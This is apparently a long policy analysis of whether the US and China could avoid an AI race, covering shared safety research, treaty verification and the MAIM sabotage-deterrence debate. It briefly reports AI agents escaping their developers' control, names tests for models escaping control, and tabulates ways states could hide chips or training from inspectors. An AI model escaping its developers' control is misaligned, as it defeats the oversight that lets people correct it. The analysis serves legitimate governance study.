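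Many AI researchers take the danger more seriously. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 of them, in which 38% to 51%, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. A leader who applied that estimate to a race would be in the lower two rows of the worked example. But the survey covered advanced AI in general, not how much a race would add to the risk. The game also depends on what leaders think, which the survey didn't measure.

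Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried too. They cite the Bletchley summit, the government institutes that now test AI models, and polls in which most Americans say AI threatens humanity. But most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and American policy has since shown both more and less concern. Rendall and colleagues report that many federal employees who worked on AI, including some who worked on safety, lost their jobs in the Trump administration's cuts in early 2025. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave leaders a concrete example of AI agents escaping their developers' control, but it hurt nobody, and a sceptic could treat it as an ordinary security failure.

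Even leaders who believe in the danger may not act on it. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats each country as a single rational player, while an American president faces elections every four years. The drawbacks of restraint would appear early and be easy to blame on the president, while the benefit would be a catastrophe that didn't happen, possibly long after the president had left office.

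Leaders may also disagree about the risks. Suppose the American government puts them at 1% and 2%, and the Chinese government puts them at 10% and 20%. By its own estimates, the American government should race whatever China does. China should hold back even if America races, because it expects -19 from holding back and -20 from racing. The more fearful government falls behind, so it has a strong reason to convince the other that the danger is real. But a government that was secretly racing would also want its rival to be afraid, so the rival has reason to doubt such warnings. Evidence that the rival can check for itself, such as a test it can run on its own models, would be more persuasive.

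### Safety research that rivals could share

Rendall and colleagues argue that joint safety research might succeed even if the two countries can't agree to limit AI, because neither gains if the other loses control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. These devices don't make bombs more powerful, so sharing the information made the United States safer without strengthening the Soviet arsenal.

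A state that shares safety research doesn't need to trust its rival. If American researchers publish a reliable method of keeping an AI under control, the United States benefits when Chinese developers use it, even if China publishes nothing in return. An agreement to limit AI development requires much more trust, because a country that complies alone may fall behind.

Some safety research also helps a rival compete or attack, which makes cooperation difficult. In 2025 Ben Bucknall of the University of Oxford and his co-authors examined which areas of technical AI safety suit cooperation between geopolitical rivals. Promising areas include some verification methods, standards for managing risk, and some tests for dangerous behaviour. The best candidates reduce a danger that crosses borders and reveal little about how to build a better model. Few kinds of research meet both conditions completely,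 so governments would usually have to share part of the work and withhold the rest.

| Work | Why both sides gain | What each side would withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of serious incidents | A developer can look for the same fault in its own models | Customer data and details of the model's design |
| Tests for signs that a model is escaping control | A rival that spots the signs is more likely to stop in time | Results that reveal the strengths of unreleased models |
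| Safeguards against biological weapons, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA | A pandemic would reach both countries | Exactly which knowledge would help an attacker most |
| Ways to prove compliance with an agreement without revealing secrets | Neither side has to rely on the other's word | Chip designs and model weights |
| Methods of making models follow their developers' intentions | A rival's AI is less likely to cause a disaster | Methods that also make models much more capable |

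The last row is the hardest to divide. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback to make models behave as intended. People rate a model's answers, and the model learns from the ratings. The same method helped turn language models into useful commercial products. A technique that makes an AI agent follow instructions more reliably would also make it more effective in combat or hacking. By contrast, a shared definition of a serious incident would give neither side a military advantage.

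Cybersecurity is difficult for a different reason. Both countries would benefit from repairing flaws in software they both use, but a country that alone knows about a flaw can use it against the other until someone repairs it. A demanding test of a model's hacking ability may also show an attacker how to use the model. Governments are therefore unlikely to share such tests in full, or the details of how they protect their own models from theft.

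Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest cooperating not only on technical research but also on preventing misuse, helping societies adapt to advanced AI, and building shared systems for managing AI agents. Rendall and colleagues recommend starting by bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety.

Shared research could also make a race more attractive by making it safer. In the worked example, two governments that put the risks at 10% and 20% both hold back and each get 3. If joint research cut the risks to 1% and 2%, both would race and each get -2. But if the governments would have raced anyway at risks of 8% and 12%, the same research would improve each side's result from -12 to -2. The case for sharing is therefore strongest when the governments expect that they won't be able to restrain each other.

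## The argument that rivals cannot trust each other to hold back

Two governments may both fear a catastrophe and still expect each other to race. Sceptics of restraint, who need not deny the danger, argue that the winner could gain permanent dominance, and that a cheater could stay hidden until it was too late to respond, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme. They add that a lagging state may call for a pause in order to catch up. In the earlier example with risks of 8% and 12%, a government should hold back only if it is at least about 74% confident that its rival will too. Sceptics doubt that any government could be that confident about a rival's secret projects.

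### How a few months could become decisive

Most people who expect a decisive strategic advantage think AI will speed up AI research, turning a short lead into a large gap in ability. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models 18 months of this acceleration, starting with AI that automates the engineering side of AI research and ending with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, developers make the first half of the progress in about 15 months and the second half in three. A country following the same path three months behind would be only halfway when its rival finished. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, took several of the figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls them illustrative.

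The leader would still have to turn its AI's abilities into power over its rival, perhaps by finding a way to disable the rival's nuclear weapons. If that took a year, a three-month lead might not be enough.

The same model shows why a leader might distrust a call for a pause. The follower starts six months behind and gets most of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. It would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, because fewer new ideas would reach it as the gap closed. If both countries stopped developing better AI but kept installing chips, the gap between their AI systems would stay the same, but the time the follower would need to close it would fall to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. A state that was behind could therefore obey the agreement and still strengthen its position by building data centres during the pause. A leader can also propose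 a pause to preserve its own lead, as Chinese critics of Amodei pointed out.

### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2025, last revised May 2026) argues that once rivals are racing, even a catastrophe that would strike both gives them no reason to slow down. The model has two states that can each deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays a cost, *I*. If the AI is safe, that state wins a prize, *V*, and the other gets nothing. If it is unsafe, both suffer a catastrophe and lose *D* each. The chance that the AI is safe, *p*, rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly.

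The state that deploys first can expect *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*, and the other can expect −(1 − *p*)*D*. Both states lose the same expected amount from a catastrophe, so that term cancels out when a state compares deploying first with letting the other do so. Deploying first is better whenever *pV* is greater than *I*, however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, deploying it costs 8, and the prize is worth 20.

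| | If a catastrophe costs each state 100 | If it costs each state 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying first | -12 | -192 |
| Letting the rival deploy first | -20 | -200 |
| Nobody deploying yet | 0 | 0 |

Deploying is a bad bet in both columns, but it is still better by 8 than letting the rival deploy. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes over which states race against their own interest in this way. The region widens as the catastrophe gets worse. It covers prizes worth between 10 and 35 when the catastrophe is a loss of 100, and extends to 260 when the loss is 1,000.

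The result depends on leaving out the last row of the table. Tan's states compare deploying now with letting the rival deploy now, as if one of the two had to happen. If a government is instead unsure what its rival will do, and gets 0 if neither deploys, the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, the government should wait when it sees less than a 60% chance that the rival will deploy. For a loss of 1,000, that threshold rises to 96%.

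Tan answers that the model describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. That may be realistic, but then the model assumes distrust, so it can't be evidence for it. The basic version also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing, both sides suffer equally, and the AI is equally dangerous whoever deploys it.

Relaxing the last assumption can make the race worse. If each government believes its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 70% chance, the advantage of going first grows from 8 to 18 if the loss from a catastrophe is 100, and to 108 if the loss is 1,000. Under these beliefs, a government has more reason to race the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be.

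Sharing the prize would help. In the first column, guaranteeing the loser about 42% of it would remove the incentive to deploy before the combined benefits to both countries outweighed the risk. But a state that had won a decisive strategic advantage could keep everything, so the loser would have to trust it to share when nobody could force it to.

### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the sceptics' best-known case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that vast numbers of copies might then compress a decade of progress into a year. He thought the resulting superintelligence would give its owner an overwhelming military advantage. He considered a treaty unstable because any government that understood the danger would also see this advantage, and could break out of the agreement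 too easily. He wanted the United States to protect its AI secrets from China, bring the work under government direction and build a comfortable lead, part of which it could use for safety. Tan cites the essay for the view that America can't risk rigorous safety testing, but omits Aschenbrenner's proposal to use part of the lead for safety.

His forecast of rapid progress has held up better than his expectations about governments. Progress has sped up, as Amodei and METR have reported. But private companies still run the leading American projects, Washington has allowed sales of some advanced chips to China, and China's published plans still prioritize applications.

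The lead is also less useful than he hoped, because a company that used it to work on safety would fall behind other American companies unless the government made them all slow down.

### What inspectors would have to check

Aschenbrenner's objection to a treaty would be much weaker if each side could catch the other cheating in time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describe many ways to check compliance, though each method has a weakness. The 2026 paper lists 28 methods for checking research bans alone.

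| What to check | How | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Monitor factories, sales records and transfers | Smuggle chips, or keep old ones off the register |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, suppliers' records, inspections | Build underground, generate power on site, or spread chips across small sites |
| Training runs | Inspectors, cameras, network measurements, rerunning declared work | Disguise training as ordinary use, or train elsewhere |
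| Research on algorithms | Interviews, resident auditors, whistleblowers | Use a small, isolated team, or AI agents |

New chips are the easiest to track. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest features. Chips already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, enough for 10 to 100 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

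Sites of that size are close to the limit of what outsiders can find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that facilities with the power of 10,000 H100s or more are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. If a state does try, outsiders can't rule out hidden sites equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

A secret data centre could be hard to detect from its electricity use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the consumption of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which a reactor like those on some aircraft carriers could supply without a grid connection. A site with 10,000 would use about 13 megawatts, and some 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity above 10 megawatts. The amount of computing that chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so in five years the larger site's computing power might need only about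 12 megawatts. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers data centres hidden on the seabed and notes that nobody had seriously studied whether outsiders could detect them.

Better chips could make declared sites easier to monitor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that could prove how much computing and data a training run used, so inspectors would not have to rely on the owner's word. They could then check that every public model came from a declared run. This check would miss a model that a government trained on older chips and kept secret.

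### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues combines most of these methods. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. It would also limit further training of existing models to 10^23, because developers have already published the weights of many powerful models and nobody can recall them. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 would have to submit the code and data and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to consent before training began.

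The treaty's limits on chips and computation work together. A group with 16 H100s, the most anyone could keep unmonitored, would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 in little more than a day. At that rate, it would pass 10^26, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about four months. The sites that outsiders can't rule out are therefore large enough to defeat the treaty's purpose.

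Governments would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit, although the smallest are expected to take until the second year, according to the draft's appendix. If one government suspected a hidden site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours, which is too little time to remove thousands of chips unnoticed. But every member of the executive council would have to approve the inspection, and at first the only members would be the United States and China. Either could veto an inspection of its own territory, though a refusal would look suspicious.

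The draft therefore leaves much of the search for secret projects to intelligence services. Both governments would receive everything the treaty's technical body learned and would add what they found through satellites, intercepted communications and spies. Each would promise not to interfere with the other's surveillance or conceal sites from it. The draft does not require spying, because Scher and colleagues expect governments to do it anyway. It also offers whistleblowers and their families protection and asylum, since even a secret data centre needs builders, technicians and suppliers who could report it.

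This arrangement suits governments that don't trust an international agency, but it makes violations harder to prove publicly. A government that learned of a hidden site from a spy might not want to reveal how it knew. The council couldn't punish either of its founding members without that member's consent. Enforcement against one superpower would therefore depend on the other being willing to act alone, through sanctions or, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes.

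Inspections also create a security risk. Inspectors who learn where a country keeps its chips and how it guards them could help their own government steal from those sites or disable them. The draft even lists making chips easier to disable as an advantage of keeping them in a few places.

### Cheaper training and AI-run research

Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years, and a group with 16 H100s could train it in nine days instead of two years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limits until they were monitoring home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of seven on its own.

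This is why the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research as well as computing. They estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, and far fewer are essential, so governments could interview many of them and track where they work. But Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers might pursue a new approach unnoticed.

Research done by AI weakens the plan further. A secret project that relied on AI agents would employ fewer people who might reveal it. The agents could also run on declared chips, because the draft lets companies keep using existing models. Inspectors can distinguish training from ordinary use fairly well, since training currently requires much faster connections between chips, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a model is answering customers' questions or designing a better algorithm.

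In 2025 Scher and colleagues could reasonably set this problem aside, because models did not then seem able to advance AI much by themselves. That was less true by late 2026. A treaty signed now would have to monitor what existing models do. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would be more intrusive and might be impossible. The delay in reaching a treaty has strengthened the sceptics' argument that rivals would cheat, but it has also made an uncontrolled race more dangerous.

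### How much detection is enough

Inspections can deter cheating without catching every violation. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other fails to respond in time, but only 1 if the other finds out in time and resumes development. Cheating therefore risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7, so a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter it.

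Several weak methods could together give a better chance of detecting a secret project than any one alone. If four independent methods each had a 10% chance of exposing the project in time, there would be a 34% chance that at least one succeeded. The real chance would probably be lower, because a state that hid a site from satellites would also try to stop its staff from talking, so the methods would tend to fail together.

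However, Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, and other values give very different answers. Sceptics would say that a decisive strategic advantage is worth far more than 3.2.

| Value of cheating successfully | Value if caught in time | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 1 | 32% |
| 10 | 1 | 83% |
| 30 | 1 | 95% |
| 30 | -30 | 46% |

Inspectors would need nearly thirty independent methods, each with a 10% chance of detecting cheating, to reach 95%, far more than any current proposal includes. The last row shows that a severe enough penalty could make up for poor detection, provided the cheater believed the other side would impose it. Much of the disagreement about verification is therefore about how much a successful cheater would gain.

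Deterring a cheater is also easier than reassuring its rival. At 32% detection, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Even with the most monitoring that both countries would pay for in Gan's example, a country that started cheating at the beginning of the pause would go undetected for the full 12 months about half the time. Those odds would do little to reassure a government that is unsure of its rival's payoffs.

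Detection must also come sooner as the pause goes on, because growing computing power shortens the time a cheater needs. In the main example, monitoring costs the two countries more than it is worth after about 19 months. If they need two months to restart development after discovering a violation, that point comes after 11 months. Halving the cost of monitoring postpones it to nearly 32 months. Closely matched rivals have less time. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

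These dates hold only if chips keep accumulating during the pause. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the executive council cap chip production, and a cap would slow the loss of warning time. If a treaty limited only training, both countries would become better prepared each year to break it.

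## The argument that threats of sabotage can restrain a race

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves sabotage as a last resort against a superpower that cheats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, rely on the threat of sabotage from the start. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into permanent dominance, and that because both sides know this, neither will try to gain such dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Part of its appeal is that neither government has to believe what the other says about its intentions.

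### From espionage to physical attack

The threat makes sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, expect that advantage to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds a better one. Other countries would fear such a project whether its owner kept control of the result or lost it. A promise of peaceful use wouldn't reassure them, because nobody could enforce it afterwards. A government that discovered such a project would respond in stages:

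1. Its spies watch the rival's data centres, networks and researchers for signs of a recursion.
2. It warns the rival which activities it will not accept.
3. It secretly disrupts training runs with cyberattacks.
4. It attacks openly, first through computer networks and then by destroying data centres or their power supply.
5. If the project continues, it threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

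Each stage gives the rival a chance to back down. The attacker also gives up something each time, even if only the secret of how it got into a network, so an attack is a more credible signal than a warning. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, Delaney notes that many of China's past "final warnings" led to little.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present MAIM as both a forecast and a policy. They expect states to threaten sabotage whatever anyone recommends, and they want governments to make the threats safer by discussing red lines, agreeing on an order of escalation, and building data centres in remote places where an attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the forecast realistic because frontier AI is easy to disrupt. It needs billions of dollars' worth of chips in large, hot buildings that are hard to put underground, and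 security at most AI companies is lax.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that MAIM is named after, depends on retaliation. Each side can survive a nuclear attack with enough weapons left to destroy the attacker, so neither attacks. Owning missiles does not trigger retaliation. Under MAIM, a state threatens to sabotage a rival's AI development programme, and the attack comes before the rival has harmed anyone. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for the think tank RAND, objects that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

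In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney identify seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. Both worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy but wrote in a personal capacity. They think AI clearly lacks four of the seven: an unmistakable trigger, a visible attack, a known attacker, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three, which are the ability to hit back after a first strike, the near-certain success of a counterattack, and weapons that stay under their owner's control.

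Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. A saboteur doesn't need to survive a first strike, because it acts before one, and sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody knows who did it. They compare MAIM instead to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That is a closer parallel, and it makes the results of past attacks on weapons programmes more relevant to MAIM than the long nuclear peace. The objections about triggers and visibility still apply, since a saboteur also has to know when to act.

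### How likely successful sabotage must be

Suppose a government values a successful superintelligence project at 100 and stopping at 10, and would lose 20 if a rival sabotaged the project. If the chance of successful sabotage is *q*, going ahead is worth 100(1 − *q*) − 20*q*, or 100 − 120*q*. Stopping is therefore better only when *q* exceeds 75%. Sabotage succeeds only if the rival's spies notice the project, the rival's leaders are willing to attack, and the attack works. If each of these has a 90% chance given the ones before, the combined chance is 73%, slightly below the 75% needed.

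Other assumptions move the threshold a long way:

| What changes | Chance of sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% |
| Success is worth 1,000 | 97% |
| Sabotage costs 200, because the attacker also hits other targets | 30% |
| Stopping is worth 50, because the rival stops too | 42% |
| A completed project has a 40% chance of escaping control, at a loss of 100 | 25% |
| Being sabotaged is no worse than stopping | No chance is high enough |

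The last row is an objection from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. It argues that a government loses its project whether it stops or is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a government that won't stop. That government would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose less dangerous methods if its rival reserved the worst attacks for a recursion. Its refusal to back down would also reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable case that MAIM would slow a determined racer, but the full name, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, implies that it would reliably stop one.

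A government could make sabotage more damaging by threatening other targets, as in the table's third row. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes this as a move from denial, which makes a project fail, to punishment, which makes its owner regret pursuing it. Its author, David Abecassis, thinks MAIM would need punishment to work, but notes that strategists usually consider punishment more likely than denial to cause escalation. MIRI published the essay as his view, not the institute's.

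Abecassis also argues that sabotage would only delay a project. If a government could rebuild and try again as often as it liked, the threshold in the first example would rise from 75% to about 82%. At that rate, it could expect to fail four or five times before succeeding, losing about 90 in total, and would be no better off than if it had stopped. But a delay may be enough for the saboteur. If China is six months behind, an attack that sets American developers back six months removes their lead and much of the danger of domination.

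A state considering sabotage has to weigh the benefit of hindering its rival against the added risk of war. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that an American project will let the United States dominate China, which they count as a loss of 100. An attack that halved this chance would reduce their expected loss by 25. If they count nuclear war as a loss of 1,000, the attack is worthwhile only if it adds less than 2.5 percentage points to the chance of war. Wildeford and Delaney suspect that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of domination to the risk of war.

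### Seeing a project and drawing a red line

Abecassis wants a red line that a rival must cross to reach superintelligence and that other governments can monitor. A recursion may meet neither condition. AI tools help researchers a little more each month, so a company could automate its research gradually, and no single step would seem to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish such assistance, which frontier developers already rely on, from a fully autonomous recursion. The distinction is clear enough in theory, but to apply it, a foreign spy would have to judge how much the remaining human researchers contributed.

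Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), warns that governments could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and infer a bid for superintelligence when it was preparing a national cloud service. Or they might watch the chips and miss improvements in algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025, partly because its developers had relied on such improvements. A government with a promising project would also have good reason to spread false information that made the project look less advanced.

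Even fairly good intelligence analysts would raise many false alarms if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose a government watches 20 foreign projects, one of which is attempting a recursion. Its analysts have a 90% chance of recognising that one and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each of the others. On average they would raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two-thirds of their alarms would be wrong. A second source of evidence would help, but collecting it takes time.

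Governments may not have much time to act. Arnold fears that a breakthrough could come faster than governments can confirm it, so a government that suspected one might attack rather than wait. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have recursion leading to superintelligence in months to years. In Gan's illustrative model, AI makes the last half of its progress in three months. A government with hackers already inside the rival's networks could act within that time, though it might have to skip the slow, careful escalation that is supposed to make MAIM safe.

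Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure without saying what "sufficiently" means, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Delaney adds that Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but is still more cautious than it would otherwise be. These examples show that vague threats can work, although rivals may have spared the grid for other reasons. They also concern sudden events that everyone would notice, whereas a government that crossed a vague line in AI research might not realise it until its data centres failed.

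### Protected sites and escalation

Wildeford and Delaney think developers could move training underground or spread it over many sites. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks are limited too, because developers monitor training closely and would probably notice interference and go back to the last good copy of the model. Abecassis reports that in war games, players from both sides often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but never stopped it, though he concedes that the sample is small.

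Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project against all these attacks would take so much time and effort that its owner would fall behind. Delaney argues similarly that a saboteur could hide malicious code in a model, or merely claim to have done so. The owner might then not trust the model enough to use it in its armed forces, in which case even superintelligence would give it little military advantage.

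*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that MAIM also requires projects to be secure enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals, but open enough for rival states to look inside and interfere. These aims conflict in practice. Amodei wants developers to protect model weights from theft, while Delaney's list of policies that would suit a supporter of MAIM includes stopping short of the highest security level. A government that strengthened its defences against criminals could appear to be preparing a bid for dominance.

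A strike on a data centre would be a dramatic escalation between two countries at peace, and even a cyberattack could be dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear policy review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems. It would then overestimate its own strength and take risks it would otherwise avoid.

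Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They say frightened governments would consider sabotage even if nobody had named the strategy, and that an agreed order of escalation should make them less likely to start with missiles. They are right that governments would consider sabotage anyway. But MAIM as a policy would have governments announce their threats in advance, and a leader who has publicly promised to attack may feel obliged to do it on poor evidence.

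Delaney estimates the probability of the forecast, using China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are personal judgements. The second covers only actual attacks, so the total may miss cases in which the United States holds back because it expects attacks.

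### The record of nuclear threats

Deterrence means threatening a government so that it doesn't start something, while compellence means threatening it so that it stops or reverses what it is already doing. MAIM would involve both, since a government might warn a rival not to start a recursion or demand that it stop one.

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) examined more than 200 compellent military threats between 1918 and 2001. Threats from states with nuclear weapons were no more likely to succeed than threats from states without them. However, *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) found that among 52 pairs of opponents in 20 crises, the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to prevail. Many of these pairs come from the same crises, so they offer less evidence than 52 separate confrontations would.

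Deterrence is harder to measure because a successful threat leaves no event to observe. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, found that two nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to go to war with each other than other pairs of states. Few pairs of states have both had nuclear weapons, and wars are rare, so a real effect could easily go undetected.

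Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation of their result partly favours MAIM. They argue that compellent threats work best when the threatener can seize what is in dispute and would suffer little for carrying out the threat. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition. A covert cyberattack can disable the project in dispute, and the attacker may face few consequences if it stays secret. A missile strike on a nuclear power could have severe consequences for the attacker. By their reasoning, threats to carry out the first stages of MAIM are more believable than threats to carry out the last, even though the last stages do the most damage.

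The nuclear record also includes false alarms. On 9 November 1979, a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a large Soviet attack, but other sensors showed no missiles. On 26 September 1983, sunlight on clouds triggered a Soviet satellite warning of five American missiles, which the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged false. The fact that these alarms did not lead to war does not show that the danger was small. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year since the first Soviet test in 1949, there would still have been a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one.

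Officers in 1979 and 1983 had minutes to decide, but they could compare one warning system with another, and a false alarm would become clear when no missiles arrived. A government worried about a rival's AI would probably have weeks or months, and it could start with a response far milder than a nuclear launch. However, it couldn't use radar to check whether its suspicion was right. A mistaken belief about a secret AI project might last for years and lead to many attacks, each giving the victim a reason to hide its work better.

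### Attacks on weapons programmes

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed Iraq would use to make nuclear weapons. Using Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that Iraq had no active weapons programme before the attack and began a secret one afterwards. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The Gulf War and then inspections ended the effort.

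A ten-year delay would be enormous in AI, but the bombing also made Iraq more determined and led it to continue the work in secret, which should worry supporters of MAIM. An AI developer that lost a large data centre might likewise move to smaller, hidden ones, and its government might decide for the first time that superintelligence was a national priority.

Stuxnet, a computer worm usually attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in about 2009 and 2010. It made them spin at destructive speeds while showing operators normal readings. The attack shows that sabotage can reach a guarded site disconnected from the internet and go unnoticed for months, at little risk of war. But Abecassis cites an estimate that the worm affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and Iran replaced the broken machines and later installed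 many more. This supports Abecassis's view that such attacks mostly cause delays. AI chips might be harder to destroy this way, because developers use different kinds of chips in many places and could switch off the power once they noticed the attack.

Military attacks in June 2025 did more damage to Iran's nuclear programme, but afterwards inspectors could not confirm where its enriched uranium was. Israel began its attacks on 13 June, and on 22 June American bombers hit three nuclear sites, including the enrichment plant at Fordow, deep inside a mountain. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the programme had been delayed by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Before the war, inspectors had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below weapons grade. Iran suspended cooperation with them after the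 attacks.

In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, heavy bombs reached a site buried to survive them, which counts against the hope that a bunker would protect an AI project from attack. But the attackers could not destroy what Iranian scientists knew, and they lost track of the most important nuclear material. Model weights are easier to move than uranium, and a developer can keep a copy in another country. Chips are a better target, since a project can't run without them and few factories can make replacements.

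Iraq and Iran also had no nuclear weapons, and both were much weaker than the states that attacked them. Iran answered the American strikes by firing missiles at a US base in Qatar, after giving notice, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June. An attack on American or Chinese data centres would target a nuclear power, and the three cases provide little evidence of how that would end. They also leave out any government that never started a weapons programme because it feared an attack, so they may make threats look less effective than they are.

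### Deterrence as a way to an agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that mutual sabotage will keep the peace for some years, until governments can move to a system with reliable verification. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer cooperation to racing, but accept that carefully designed deterrence might discourage a rival from racing. Governments that felt safe would have little reason to accept inspections, which are expensive and intrusive, but fear of sabotage might lead them to welcome a way to prove that their data centres were harmless.

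Abecassis argues that this reasoning is circular. A government is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening to attack projects that cross a red line, but without inspections it can't tell which projects have crossed it. It could threaten other targets, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI, but this would amount to blackmail and might provoke the war it was meant to prevent. He suggests drawing the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can see. That would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI and bring MAIM close to the limits in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which he co-wrote.

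Deterrence and agreement can each supply what the other lacks. In the first worked example, a government stops only if the chance of sabotage exceeds 75%. If its rival has a 50% chance of discovering the project, then a 90% chance of deciding to attack and a 90% chance of succeeding, the combined chance is about 41%, far too low. Inspections that raised the chance of discovery to 90% would bring it to 73%, still slightly too low. An agreement that made stopping worth 50, because the rival stopped as well, would lower the threshold to 42%, just above the 41% chance of sabotage without inspections. With both, the chance of sabotage is 73% and the threshold is 42%, so the government has good reason to stop.

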